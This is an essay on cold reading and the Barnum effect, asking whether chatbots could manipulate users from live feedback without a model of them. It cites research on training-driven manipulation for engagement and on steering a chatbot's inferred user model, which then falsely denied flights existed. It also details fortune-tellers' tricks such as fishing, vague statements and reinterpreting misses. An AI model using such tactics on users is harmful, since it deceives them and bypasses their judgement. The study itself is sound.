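# Cold Reading, Scripted Cons and Manipulation by Live Feedback

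## Knowing a person and reacting to a person

Cold reading is the practice of persuading a stranger that one knows all about him, without having gathered any information in advance. A fortune-teller who has never met her client relies on what she knows about people in general, and watches his face and reacts to what she sees. A fraudster who has studied his victim's life, and knows her bank, her late husband's name and the month she moved house, can rely on that knowledge instead, so he doesn't need to watch her face and can work by letter. Either of them may end up with a person who believes something false and pays for it.

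Magicians and psychologists have long written about such techniques, often to explain why sensible people come away from a psychic convinced. Chatbots have renewed interest in the subject. A chatbot may have no information about a user at the start, but it receives the user's reaction to everything it writes. As with a fortune-teller, the question is how much influence it can gain from those reactions.

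### Hot and cold reading

Chris Roe's *Cold Reading*, in the Psi Encyclopedia, repeats the explanation that the term comes from mediums' slang, in use by 1924, for a customer who walks in "cold", unknown to the fortune-teller. Hot reading is the same performance with information that the reader has secretly collected beforehand. Sources range from telephone directories to the client's cheque, for which one manual for professionals lists eleven useful facts, and social media have made collecting information much easier. In 1986 the magician James Randi and the electronics expert Alexander Jason caught the American television preacher Peter Popoff using hot reading. With a radio scanner, they picked up his wife's voice as she told him, through a receiver in his ear, what audience members had written on their prayer cards.

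A later sting shows the difference between hot and cold reading. In 2017 the sceptics Susan Gerbic and Mark Edward went to a medium's show under false names, with invented Facebook profiles to match. Other people had filled in the profiles, and neither Gerbic nor Edward knew what was in them. The medium still gave them details from the profiles. Their reactions could not have revealed facts they didn't know, so somebody must have looked the profiles up.

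Ray Hyman, a psychologist who read palms for money in his teens, defines cold reading more loosely. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) counts directories and a search of the client's coat among the things a cold reader may use, though he adds that most readers can do without them. Roe objects that a reader who has searched the coat is no longer doing a cold reading. Roe's usage is more helpful here, because cold reading is interesting for what the reader can do without such information. Performers mix the methods freely, so one can seldom tell from a single impressive statement which method the performer used.

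### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation here means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Persuasion is the wider category and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including an honest argument that the listener is free to check and reject.

Researchers at Google DeepMind draw nearly the same distinctions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. As in most experiments in this area, counting changed minds measures persuasion but doesn't show whether a participant gave way to a good argument, a trick, or some of each. The researchers therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" and count manipulative tactics separately.

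Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The definition above leaves out bare pressure, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, where the target can see what is happening. "Bypassing judgement" is also vague. Taken literally, it covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but very little that people ordinarily do to each other, and a looser reading would include dressing up for a job interview. The fake psychic and the swindler clearly count as manipulators under almost any reading, because both lie.

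The definition of manipulation used here does not require intention, although Akbulut and colleagues require that the manipulator subvert the target's reasoning deliberately, and many philosophers agree. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to define intention precisely enough to apply to a machine, and the definitions it discusses depend on the machine's own model of the world. In one, a system intends a result only if it foresees that its action will bring the result about. In another, the action must be at least as good as any alternative according to the system's model. If manipulation required intention in that sense, anything without a model would be incapable of manipulation by definition, and there would be no point in running experiments to find out whether it could manipulate anyone.

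Some philosophers do not think a manipulator has to get into the target's head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Klenk holds that a kind of negligence is enough, in which the manipulator uses a method of influence without regard to whether it shows the target any reason to do what the manipulator wants. Shlomo Cohen lists "getting into the target's head" among the marks of manipulation, but as one of several features, none of which is necessary.

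### Models of people, and models of a person

A generic model is knowledge of what people in general, or people of a certain kind, believe, want and do. A shopkeeper who puts sweets beside the till has a generic model, because he knows that bored children pester their parents and need not have met the child. An individual model is a representation of what one particular person believes, wants or will do. A woman has an individual model of her husband if she knows that he will refuse an invitation at breakfast but accept it after dinner.

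A cold reader can infer a lot about a client from general knowledge. Hyman advises aspiring readers to study opinion polls and statistical abstracts, since a client's age, education, home region and parents' religion predict his vote and many of his opinions. He also retells a story from the magician John Mulholland, set in the 1930s, in which a character reader used general knowledge to guess a client's personal situation. The client, a woman of about thirty, wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and a brand of shoe then advertised for people with foot trouble. The reader reasoned that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now worked on her feet. Since women mostly came to him about love or money, he concluded that a man had proposed to her, that she wanted to accept, and that she felt guilty about marrying so soon. He told her to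 go ahead, and by Mulholland's account he had guessed right.

At each step, the cold reader applied a general rule about people to something he could see, and so built a model of a particular woman he had just met. But this is a magician's anecdote about a success. People don't retell the failures, such as a reading that went wrong because the woman happened to like black.

A model of a person can also be either explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a separate component that someone can inspect and query, such as a doctor's file on a patient or a swindler's notebook. An implicit model is information about people spread through a system's behaviour or internal states. A barman who starts pouring a regular's usual drink when the regular walks in has an implicit model of that customer, even if he could not write down many of his customers' habits. Most of what people know about each other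 is probably implicit, and so is whatever a chatbot has learned about people from its training text.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and to use them to predict or influence behaviour. It is one way of making and using models of people, but a model doesn't require it. A mail-order firm that records which customers buy after a second reminder can predict their behaviour quite well without attributing any beliefs to them.

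### Two kinds of feedback

A feedback channel is any route by which a target's reactions reach the influencer and can change what the influencer does next. The reactions may be words, a frown, a click, a payment or silence.

Within-conversation feedback consists of a person's reactions that the influencer uses to choose the next move with that same person. A car salesman uses it when he sees a customer glance at her children and switches from engine power to seat belts. Training feedback consists of reactions from many people that change how a system behaves in later conversations. The human equivalent is a comedian who tours the same act for a year, cutting the jokes that get no laughs and keeping the ones that do. By the last night, the act works on an audience even though he knows nothing about the people in it.

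Software developers collect training feedback on an enormous scale. Carroll and colleagues write that a system could learn to raise approval, clicks and watch time by manipulating people, even if no designer wanted it to. In their example, a video service scored on engagement might do best by steering viewers into a very long series, which they keep watching because they have already put so many hours into it.

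A reaction in conversation gives information about one person at that moment, while training feedback gives information about people in general. Training therefore tends to produce a generic model of people, usually an implicit one. It can also teach the skill of using live reactions. A comedian on tour learns how to read an audience as well as which jokes to keep, and a chatbot trained on people's reactions could likewise learn to make better use of the reactions it gets in each new conversation.

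### What counts as a model

Whether feedback can replace a model depends a good deal on what "model" means, and it is easy to choose a definition that settles the question in advance.

If any internal state that correlates with a person counts as a model of that person, then a fortune-teller has a model of her client as soon as he nods and she changes her next sentence, because something in her head now varies with something about him. Under this definition, nobody could respond to feedback from a person without having a model of them.

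Research on chatbots shows why correlation is too weak a standard for saying that a system has a model of a person. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a "user model" inside an open chatbot, Llama-2-Chat. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict the user's age, gender, education and social class. The best probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the same attributes from the text of the conversations alone, using counts of short strings, with 92 to 98 per cent accuracy. The transcripts therefore also correlate with the users' attributes, although a transcript is not a model of the user. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written both sides of those conversations, with instructions to let the user's attribute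 show. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

Suppose instead that a model of a person counts only if it is a separate, inspectable component. Hardly any manipulator has one. Con artists may keep notes, but a fortune-teller has only her memory and habits, and a chatbot like Llama-2-Chat has no separate component for information about the user, so researchers have to build a tool to look for that information. Under this definition, an engineer could comply with a rule against modelling people just by not putting the model in a separate component.

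The working definition falls between the two. A model of a target is information about the target that the influencer keeps and uses to predict how the target will respond to moves the influencer has not yet tried.

A fortune-teller can react to a client without having a model of him. If her only rule is to carry on when he leans forward and change the subject when he leans back, she might get through an hour and seem to know him well. But she could predict his response to a remark about his brother, a subject that never came up, no better than anybody else could. If she instead notices that he stiffened at "money" and again at "your work", decides that he has lost his job, and picks a remark about pride that she has not tried on him before, she is using an individual model that she built from his reactions over a few minutes.

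An influencer can react directly to a person's feedback or use it to build a model of that person, and the two may look identical to an onlooker. Cutting off the feedback partway through could distinguish them. A cold reader who has built a model of the client should keep some of her advantage, while one who has only been reacting should fall back to what she could say to any client of that sort.

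Reinforcement learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has a similar distinction. Model-based methods use a model, which is anything that lets a program predict how its surroundings will respond before it acts. Model-free methods have no such model and come to favour the actions that have led to reward. The distinction is less clear for large language models because nearly every sentence they produce is new. When a new sentence works on a new person, its success alone doesn't show whether the system predicted the response or produced something close enough to what worked before.

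Experiments that alter a chatbot's internal state are more informative than probes that only read it. Chen and colleagues also altered the state, setting it to represent a user of low social class. The chatbot then stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii and said there were none. Garg's objection does not apply to this result, because it concerns what probes can read and does not address what the chatbot uses.

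Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, went further with three newer open models. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation, such as the user's education or continent, and compressed the internal state behind the answers into 128 numbers. They then altered these numbers and wrote them back into the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the answer about the chosen attribute 78 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for a random change of the same size. Answers about other attributes also shifted 37 per cent of the time. The edits affected behaviour too. Changing the intention that a model attributed to its user changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

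That is good evidence that a chatbot keeps information about a user during a conversation and uses it, but weaker evidence that it predicts the user's responses. A chatbot might suggest cheaper holidays to a user it has classed as poor because its training text tends to pair poverty with cheaper holidays, without estimating how this user will respond. These systems have most of what the working definition of an individual model requires, but whether they also make such predictions is still open.

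### What can make up for not knowing the person

An influencer who has no model of the particular person still has three resources. The first is generic regularities, meaning what is true of most people, or of most people of a certain age or class. In Hyman's account, the cold reader starts by assuming that people are more alike than different and that the same transitions, such as marriage, work and old age, cause most of their troubles.

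Targets do some of the sorting themselves through self-selection. Hyman's cold reader can assume that anyone who comes to her, apart from sightseers and troublemakers, is worried about love, money or health and wants somebody to listen, so she doesn't have to find out who in town is unhappy. Similarly, a swindler who writes to a million addresses doesn't need to know anything about the people who throw the letter away.

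Feedback is the third, and the only one that is about the particular person. It is also the easiest to remove, because a screen between reader and client blocks it without changing the generic regularities or the self-selection. This lets experimenters measure what each contributes.

The question matters in practice for AI because some researchers have proposed keeping models of people out of powerful systems altogether. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives as one reason that manipulating people is "much easier" with a good psychological model of them. That comparison leaves open how hard manipulation would be without the model. Would a system that had no model of people, but could see their reactions, still learn to manipulate them?

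## Statements that fit almost everyone

A fortune-teller who relied only on what is true of most people could write one reading in advance and give it to every client. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a night-club graphologist who offered to read his handwriting and cited clients' agreement with the results as proof that the method was scientific. Forer, a clinical psychologist, replied that a psychologist could get just as much agreement blindfolded. A demonstration in his introductory psychology class suggests that he was right.

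### Forer's class

The 39 students first filled in a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties and the secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later Forer handed each of them a typed personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." The class had a quiz that day, so Forer could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious, and nobody saw a neighbour's sheet.

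Forer asked the students to rate, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for an average of 4.26. They also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2 of the 13. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had something similar. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. He gave no date for the class, but Hyman puts it in 1943.

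Three weeks later Forer found a pretext to ask 32 of the students what ratings they had given. Sixteen had given the sketch the top rating, and eight of those now remembered a lower one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem. Whatever the reason, people who know that a trick has fooled them may understate how well it worked.

The demonstration had no comparison group that received a genuine sketch, or the same sketch with a different explanation. It therefore shows that people can rate a stock text highly, but not why they do.

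In 1956 another psychologist, Paul Meehl, named the phenomenon the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. He wanted to "stigmatize" test reports that fit a patient mainly because they are trivial, according to SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect* (2022). *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviewed three decades of research on the effect. It describes the typical Barnum statement as vague, flattering, two-sided (cheerful in general but sometimes depressed), or true of the client's whole group. For example, a reader might tell a student that studying is not always easy.

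### Accuracy and distinctiveness

A reader who uses such statements can be mostly right about most clients. Suppose she makes ten statements, each true of 80 per cent of people, and whether one fits a person has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that all ten fit is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. The chance that exactly nine fit is 27 per cent, eight 30 per cent and seven 20 per cent. These add up to about 88 per cent, so nearly nine clients in ten will find at least seven of the statements correct.

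Answers to real statements are not quite independent, since someone who admits to worrying will probably also admit to doubting his decisions. The calculation still comes close to the result in Forer's class, where 39 students accepted an average of 10.2 out of 13 statements. It predicts that about 37 of them would accept eight or more, and 38 did.

Accuracy, the share of statements that are true of the client, is therefore easy to achieve. Distinctiveness is how much better a reading fits the client than it fits other people, and the reading in the example has none, since any client would find eight of its statements correct on average. A friend of a hundred clients, given their shuffled readings, could only guess which belonged to whom. Forer compares such statements to saying that someone has two eyes, which is true of every vertebrate and so doesn't help tell one from another. He adds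 that almost any trait is present in everybody to some degree. A person is unusual in how much of a trait he has, and "you are critical of yourself" doesn't specify how much.

In 1955, Norman Sundberg tested whether people could recognise a personality description written about them. By Hyman's account, 44 students took the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a standard personality test, and two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each student from the results. Each student then received that sketch along with a fake one and chose the better description. Twenty-six chose the fake, so the students could not reliably pick out the sketch that was about them. Hyman also concludes that general statements persuade better than expert ones, but the numbers are too small to support that. If all 44 had chosen by tossing a coin, at least 26 would have picked the fake about one time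 in seven.

Astrology gives the same result. Startup's (1984) thesis on the subject lists three experiments in which people read an interpretation of their own birth chart alongside interpretations of other people's. People could not identify their own in any of the three. In one, they rated most of the horoscopes as moderately or extremely accurate, although only one in three was genuine.

People can see the difference between accuracy and distinctiveness if someone points it out. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1977 study in which Roger Greene asked students whether a stock sketch was accurate and, separately, whether it described them as unique persons. The students said it was accurate but didn't describe them as unique, and realised that it would fit their classmates just as well. In a later study by Harris and Greene, students rated stock sketches as more accurate than genuine test results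 but less individual. Dickson and Kelly doubt that people make this distinction unprompted, because they so often treat an accurate sketch as proof that the test works.

### What raises the ratings

Telling a client that a stock personality sketch is about him is the most dependable way to improve his opinion of it, and the words "for you" are easy to add to a horoscope or a chatbot's message. In 1972 Snyder and Larson told some students that a sketch was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Dickson and Kelly count several replications and two studies that found no statistically significant difference.

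Two years later Snyder made the pretence more elaborate. Everybody received the same sketch, supposedly from an astrologer. According to SciTechDaily, one group was told that it was true of people in general and rated it 3.24 out of 5 on average. People who had supplied the year and month of their birth gave it 3.76, and those who had also supplied the day gave it 4.38. A reprint of Hyman's article gives the last figure as 4.98, which is almost certainly a misprint, since practically everyone would have had to give full marks. Startup also describes the ratings as rising in almost a straight line across the three groups, and with 4.98 the second step would be more than twice the first. The birth dates changed only what people believed about where the sketch came from.

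Flattery also helps, within limits. Hyman and his students collected statements that at least 80 per cent of Harvard students accepted as true of themselves. Other Harvard students then sorted the statements by whether they were desirable or undesirable, and by whether they were true of students generally or of only a few. The most successful sketches were about 75 per cent desirable statements that students thought rare and 25 per cent undesirable statements that they thought common. In Hyman's view, a little criticism makes the praise believable.

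The students thought some of these statements were rare, even though at least four in five of their fellow students had accepted each one. They apparently underestimated how much they had in common. A cold reader who knows how common a trait is has an advantage over a client who doesn't, and she needs only a generic model of people to get it.

Dickson and Kelly confirm that people accept favourable sketches more readily. This may be partly because favourable statements are true of more people, so making a sketch more flattering also makes it more accurate. Hyman reduced this problem by starting from statements that nearly everybody accepted.

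Some of Hyman's other advice has held up less well. He recommends prestige and plenty of mumbo-jumbo, but in one study people who got their sketch from a friend, an admittedly inexperienced student, rated it about as highly as people who got it from a psychologist (4.05 against 4.38). According to Dickson and Kelly, the status of the source matters mainly when the sketch is unfavourable. The kind of test makes little difference, and in one experiment a short questionnaire impressed people more than a long one. Whether the sketch was a computer printout or handwritten also made no significant difference. Most of these studies used university students, who may not resemble the people who pay for readings.

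### Whether people are simply right to agree

Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements are true of them. They object to treating the Barnum effect as proof of gullibility, as psychologists often have. A self-critical person ought to agree when he reads that he is self-critical. Hardly anyone would agree that he had one brown eye and one grey one, because that is true of very few people.

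An experiment that Hyman ran in the 1950s helps to separate the reasonable part of this from the mistake. He gave two groups of students the same sketch. One group believed it came from an astrologer, and the other believed it came from a new test called the Harvard Basic Personality Profile. Both groups accepted the individual statements equally, so the objection holds for those. But the personality-test group rated the sketch as a whole significantly higher. In conversation, these students said that it described them uniquely, while the astrology group pointed out that such statements would fit anyone.

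The mistake was to conclude from "these statements are true of me" that "this is a description of me in particular". If a lecturer at Harvard says that a sketch comes from a serious test, a student has some reason to think it is about him, and he goes wrong because the lecturer has lied. The text itself gave the students who believed in the test no more reason than the others to think the sketch was unique to them, so that impression came from the label.

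The label does not always matter. Snyder, Larsen and Bloom (1976), in *Acceptance of general personality interpretations*, found no difference in acceptance between sketches supposedly based on psychology, handwriting and astrology. Hyman remarks that students in the 1950s had a lower opinion of astrology than students twenty years later, which may explain the conflicting results. If so, acceptance depends on whether the client respects the method.

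Forer's figures support the same view, though he did not compare labels. His students' ratings of the questionnaire were not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. The least impressed student accepted only five of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire 4.

An experiment by the astrology researcher Geoffrey Dean is harder to reconcile with the objection, because his statements were specific. Startup reports that Dean gave 22 people clear-cut descriptions of their character, each paired with its opposite, and told them which of the two their birth chart predicted. For half of them, he had secretly rearranged the chart so that its meaning was as close as possible to the reverse. People with genuine charts accepted 96 per cent of the predicted descriptions and 14 per cent of the opposites. People with reversed charts accepted 97 and 17 per cent.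 Dean had prepared the interpretations before he met the participants, and had warned them all twice about errors of judgement.

The subjects were interested in astrology, and some had been ready to pay for a horoscope. Dean sat with them and answered questions while they decided. The result may not apply to people less willing to believe, but a description need not even be true of most people for a willing client to accept it.

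### When the client supplies the meaning

Clients do much to make a reading fit. A man who hears that he has "doubts about a recent decision" searches his memory, thinks of the car he bought in March, and may later remember that the reader knew about it. Psychologists call it subjective validation when a person counts a statement as correct because he can find something in his own life to match it. DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes* describes this as a broader bias that plays a part in the Barnum effect. Hyman thinks his most important advice to readers is to make the client responsible for finding the fit. The reader should warn the client that her meaning may not come across exactly, and that he must translate it into terms of his own life.

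The sociologist Harold Garfinkel tested an extreme case. By Hyman's account, Garfinkel's subjects believed that a psychiatry department was trying out new ways of giving advice. Each one described the background of a serious personal problem, then asked a counsellor in the next room a series of yes-or-no questions. The counsellor was an experimenter who took his answers from a table of random numbers. The typical subject was nevertheless sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

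For example, a student might ask a counsellor whether he should leave college and get a "no". He decides that the counsellor is thinking of his parents. He then asks whether he should talk to them about it, gets another "no", and concludes that the counsellor has seen how badly they would take it. The student has chosen every topic and supplied every reason. The counsellor needs no knowledge of this student or of students in general, and he doesn't react to anything the student says. A cold reader who turns her guesses into questions and listens to the replies has far more information to use.

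Hyman gives no figures for the experiment, so we can't tell how many subjects were harder to please. He argues that the subjects were not foolish. All communication depends on listeners filling in what the speaker leaves out, which they do by assuming that the speaker means something. In a 1948 experiment by Solomon Asch, people who thought that Thomas Jefferson had praised "a little rebellion" took it to mean minor agitation, while people who attributed the same sentence to Lenin took it to mean violent revolution. Both groups made sensible guesses about what the speaker probably meant. The assumption fails only when nobody means anything, as with a table of random numbers.

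Making someone feel understood is different from getting him to do something. Garfinkel's counsellor could not have steered his subjects towards a chosen decision, because chance picked the answers. A fixed text can at least influence how people describe themselves. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 study in which people read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and liking for change. On a later personality questionnaire, those given the "high" profile rated themselves higher on these traits. The study did not test whether they behaved differently. Several other experiments found that people trusted the test and the tester more after receiving a sketch, and a swindler could use that trust to get what she wanted next.

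### Fortune-telling with chatbots

In 2026 three groups of researchers published studies of people in China who ask language models to tell their fortunes. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments about fortune-telling with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from the social network Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. A language model sorted them by attitude, and the researchers compared its judgement with that of two people on a sample of 224 comments. About 43 per cent expressed belief in the readings, 18 per cent expressed disbelief, and the rest took no clear position. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,045 posts from RedNote and another network, Weibo, by hand, and classed 61 per cent as positive and 6 per cent as negative. Both groups also interviewed users. *Re-Tell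 the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with three weeks of observation and 1,842 posts and comments.

Users mostly called a reading accurate when it matched facts they already knew. One student was impressed that DeepSeek had suggested a career in finance or social media, since she was studying financial management and ran her student council's new media. Another user marvelled that it had correctly mentioned a change of school in the fourth grade. That claim is much more specific than Forer's, but when thousands of people ask for such details, some will get a correct guess by chance.

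Other readings were unlikely to be wrong. A woman told Li and colleagues that her boyfriend, who often drove carelessly, would draw tarot cards and ask DeepSeek whether he had gotten a traffic ticket. Sometimes it replied that the police might have seen him but were too lazy to write one. If no ticket came, that answer was right, and so was the answer that he had nothing to worry about. The couple thought the chatbot was incredibly accurate.

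Users can also reject a reading and ask for another. A businessman told Ling and colleagues that he made the chatbot redo a fortune until he was happy with it. If each reading has a 40 per cent chance of pleasing him, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of four will, even if the chatbot does not adjust to his rejections. A human fortune-teller would charge for each one. Some users noticed that the readings had little to do with them. One complained that they seemed to come from a preset model, and another that the chatbot always told her to stay hopeful and that she was worthy of love.

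The high proportion of believers in these posts is no evidence that the readings were accurate, because people choose whether to post. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they will get a job, the chatbot says yes to all, and 200 do. If one in ten of those who get a job posts about it, and one in a hundred of those who don't, 20 posts will report a success and eight a failure. A researcher who reads them will find a success rate of 71 per cent for a prediction that was right 20 per cent of the time. If people posted at different rates, the same prediction could appear to have almost any success rate.

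The posts are also selected in other ways, since people with no interest in fortune-telling seldom join these discussions, as Li and colleagues point out, and the network's algorithm promotes sensational posts. Lin and colleagues collected the top 200 RedNote posts for each search term, and the posts in their final sample had an average of 620 likes. Even the complaints are suspect, because some came from professional fortune-tellers who called DeepSeek useless to advertise their own services. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to test whether users can pick out their own reading from readings for other people, as others have done with horoscopes.

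People who believe a reading may not act on it. The users Lin and colleagues interviewed said the fortunes rarely changed their beliefs or decisions, although some had made small adjustments to their behaviour. But people are not always good judges of what has influenced them, and half of Forer's most impressed students misremembered their ratings within three weeks.

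## How a cold reading uses the client's reactions

A reader who uses one fixed text says the same thing to a man whose wife has left him and a man whose shop is failing. Both may call it accurate, but neither hears about the problem that brought him. To address that problem, a reader who has done no research must learn about it from the client during the session.

In *An Overview of Cold Reading Strategies*, Roe and Roxburgh rank the techniques by how much the reader needs from the client. The stock spiel ranks lowest. It is a prepared text that needs nothing from the client and can even be sent by post. In pigeon-holing, the reader decides at a glance what sort of person the client is and talks about what such people usually worry about. In what they call true cold reading, she adjusts to his silent reactions, such as nods and frowns, and in warm reading she uses what he tells her. Hot reading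 ranks highest. The higher techniques produce more specific statements, and a reader switches between techniques as the client gives her more or less to use.

This account of cold reading draws on manuals that performers sell privately to each other, and on a day spent filming a semi-retired professional's readings for three women. Two of the readings were very well received. Most descriptions of cold reading come from practitioners, who know what readers do but are less reliable on which parts of it matter, because satisfied clients can seldom tell them why they are satisfied.

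### Before the first guess

In *Manual for Cold Reading Workshop*, Hyman (2012) teaches beginners to look the client over in a fixed order, from hair to shoes, and to note anything unusual, such as casual shoes with a business suit. The professional whom Roe and Roxburgh filmed valued the first few moments most, because the client doesn't yet know the reading has begun. In Mulholland's anecdote about the widow, the reader needed nothing from his client beyond this first look.

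A client's age and sex narrow down their likely concerns a good deal. One manual that Roe and Roxburgh quote lists the main concerns as sex and relationships up to about 25; jobs, money and the home until the mid-thirties; then children's futures and parents' health; and, from about 45, the client's own health and marriage. A performer called G. B. Anderson built an act around age and sex, with six stock readings, one each for men and women in three age groups. He would announce that somebody in the audience was concerned about a business deal, ask anyone with that concern to raise a hand, and pick the person who best fitted the reading he had ready. Hyman met a mentalist who had performed Anderson's act at a Cape Cod nightclub every night for a summer.

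A reader can use pigeon-holing to infer what a man like her client probably worries about, but she needs his help to find out what worries him in particular.

In 1977 Hyman reduced cold reading to thirteen rules, several of which are about getting the client to help. The reader should act with confidence but make modest claims, so that the client doesn't treat the session as a battle of wits. She should make him responsible for working out how her statements fit his life, which also lets her blame him if the reading goes badly. She should also use a prop, such as tarot cards or the client's palm, to give her something to study while she thinks of her next sentence. If she holds his hand, she can also feel it tense.

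A palm reader can get the client to reveal his problem before she has said anything about him. She explains that time is short and asks whether to begin with the heart line (love), the fate line (work and money), the head line or the health line. She infers his problem from the line he picks, while he thinks he is only choosing where to begin.

### Guesses that are hard to get wrong

In *Full Facts Book of Cold Reading*, the magician Ian Rowland gives names to many of the statements a reader might open with. A "rainbow ruse" credits the client with a trait and its opposite, for example by calling him usually retiring but the life and soul of the party when the mood takes him. A "Jacques statement" fits the client's age, for example by telling a man in his late thirties that he wonders what became of his youthful dreams. A "fuzzy fact" sounds factual but leaves plenty of room for interpretation,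 such as a connection with a cold place like Maine, or perhaps a warm one like Florida. A "good chance guess" can seem right whatever the client answers. If the reader asks "You don't work with children, do you?", she can follow a no with "I thought not" and a yes with "I thought so".

Other statements sound too specific to be guesses but are true of many people. Rowland's list includes a box of unsorted photographs, medicines past their use-by date and clothing the client has never worn. These statements are usually thought to work because people don't realise how common such things are. Roe and Roxburgh report that the psychologist Susan Blackmore tested this by surveying *Daily Telegraph* readers, with mixed results. Almost a third agreed with statements such as having a scar on the left knee, so these are better guesses than they sound. But the respondents thought the statements were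 more likely to be true of other people than of themselves, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

Hyman's favourite opening came from Christian Dion, a London psychic who gave readings on the radio. The reader says she has the impression that "you, or someone close to you" has made, or is considering, an important career change. Suppose one person in ten has done either in the past year, and the client is close to ten people. The chance that the statement is true of at least one of these eleven people is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69 per cent. When Hyman tried this opening on a woman who had rung a radio station, she answered at once, "That's my son!"

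### Fishing and watching

The caller had supplied the son. Getting clients to supply information in this way is called fishing, and Roe and Roxburgh describe three ways to do it. The crudest is to ask outright. A subtler reader phrases her question as a statement, looks puzzled by the message she is supposedly receiving, and waits for the client to explain it. The third way is to ask about one subject while appearing to talk about another. If she says that someone in the family has been ill and the client replies that his wife had the flu, he has told her that he is married. All three work only if the client doesn't notice, or at least doesn't remember, that he was the source.

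The reader learns less from a client's silent reactions than from what he says. The manuals list leaning forward, nodding, blinking and blushing as signs that she is on the right track, and frowning or folded arms as signs that she isn't. Some readers use a chair that squeaks, or a glass-topped table through which they can see the client's hands and feet. Since people show agreement differently, one author recommends starting with harmless questions, such as whether the client has had a reading before, to see what his face does when he says yes.

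The reader uses these signs to decide which topics to pursue. She brings up a topic in general terms, adds detail if the client seems interested, and otherwise moves on to the next. The professional whom Roe and Roxburgh filmed predicted a holiday in two of his readings. When one woman reacted badly, he changed the holiday to a day out with friends. Another was delighted, so he added that she would go to India or Egypt and ride a camel.

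It is hard to know how much the silent signs contribute. Roe and Roxburgh suspect that the manuals overstate the value of the subtler ones, and according to a reviewer, Rowland doesn't think body language is important and regards fishing as only a small part of the explanation. Hyman's experience on the radio gives these views some support. He spent two hours taking calls at a Buffalo station as the psychic "Mr X", unable to see the callers. He had prepared on the plane by reading *Passages*, Gail Sheehy's book about the crises of each decade of adult life. All the callers rated their readings as extremely accurate. But he still had some feedback, because he could hear them, and he was surprised at how much he learned from the way they said hello.

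A reader can use the client's reactions only to choose between possibilities she has already thought of, even if she notices every reaction. She can learn from a nod that the client has children, but not what their names are, unless she happens to say them. To learn something very hard to guess, such as that his brother died in a car crash, she has to hear it from the client or get it from a source outside the room. According to Hyman, a reading is also unlikely to give the client facts he doesn't already know, though it may help him see his problem differently.

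### Misses, and the client's own words

A reader who guesses all the time is often wrong. In Hyman's manual, the first remedy is to reinterpret the statement. If the client hasn't taken the overseas trip the reader described, the reader can say that he soon will, or that a friend has. The reader can also turn a literal statement into a metaphor. One reader told Hyman that she saw him working in his garden. He had no garden and disliked gardening, but when she learned that he was a professor, she explained that the plants were his students. Sometimes the reader need only say it is odd that the sign is wrong, and the client will find an explanation himself.

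Clients often reinterpret a wrong statement to make it fit, without being prompted. On the radio, Hyman told a caller named Julie that a new opportunity had opened up for her. She replied that the opportunity was her husband's, and then called the reading "remarkably accurate".

Roe and Roxburgh found virtually no experimental evidence for the common and plausible claim that clients recall the accurate parts of a reading better than the inaccurate ones. Misses may do little to weaken a reading even if clients remember them, because a client who has come about one problem cares mainly about whether the reader finds it. He can remember that she also talked about travel and still go home impressed.

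A miss matters even less in front of an audience. In 2002 the American network ABC hired Rowland to imitate a medium in front of 20 volunteers who were open to the idea of messages from the dead. According to Skeptic's *How to Convince People You Are Psychic*, he had memorised the 18 most popular names for each sex and a list of things that many people keep at home. The name "Karen" matched the granddaughter of somebody's cousin. When he mentioned an out-of-date calendar, which was on his list, one woman was moved to tears. Rowland counted "connections" with seven of the volunteers. The other 13 were disappointed, but that didn't spoil the reading for her. ABC also showed only ten of the thirty minutes.

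Some wrong statements please people. Hyman repeats a story from Freud about a patient whose fortune-teller predicted she would have twins. The patient never had children, yet years later she still spoke warmly of the fortune-teller. Freud concluded that she had badly wanted children at the time and that the fortune-teller had sensed it. Hyman's last rule is therefore to tell clients what they want to hear.

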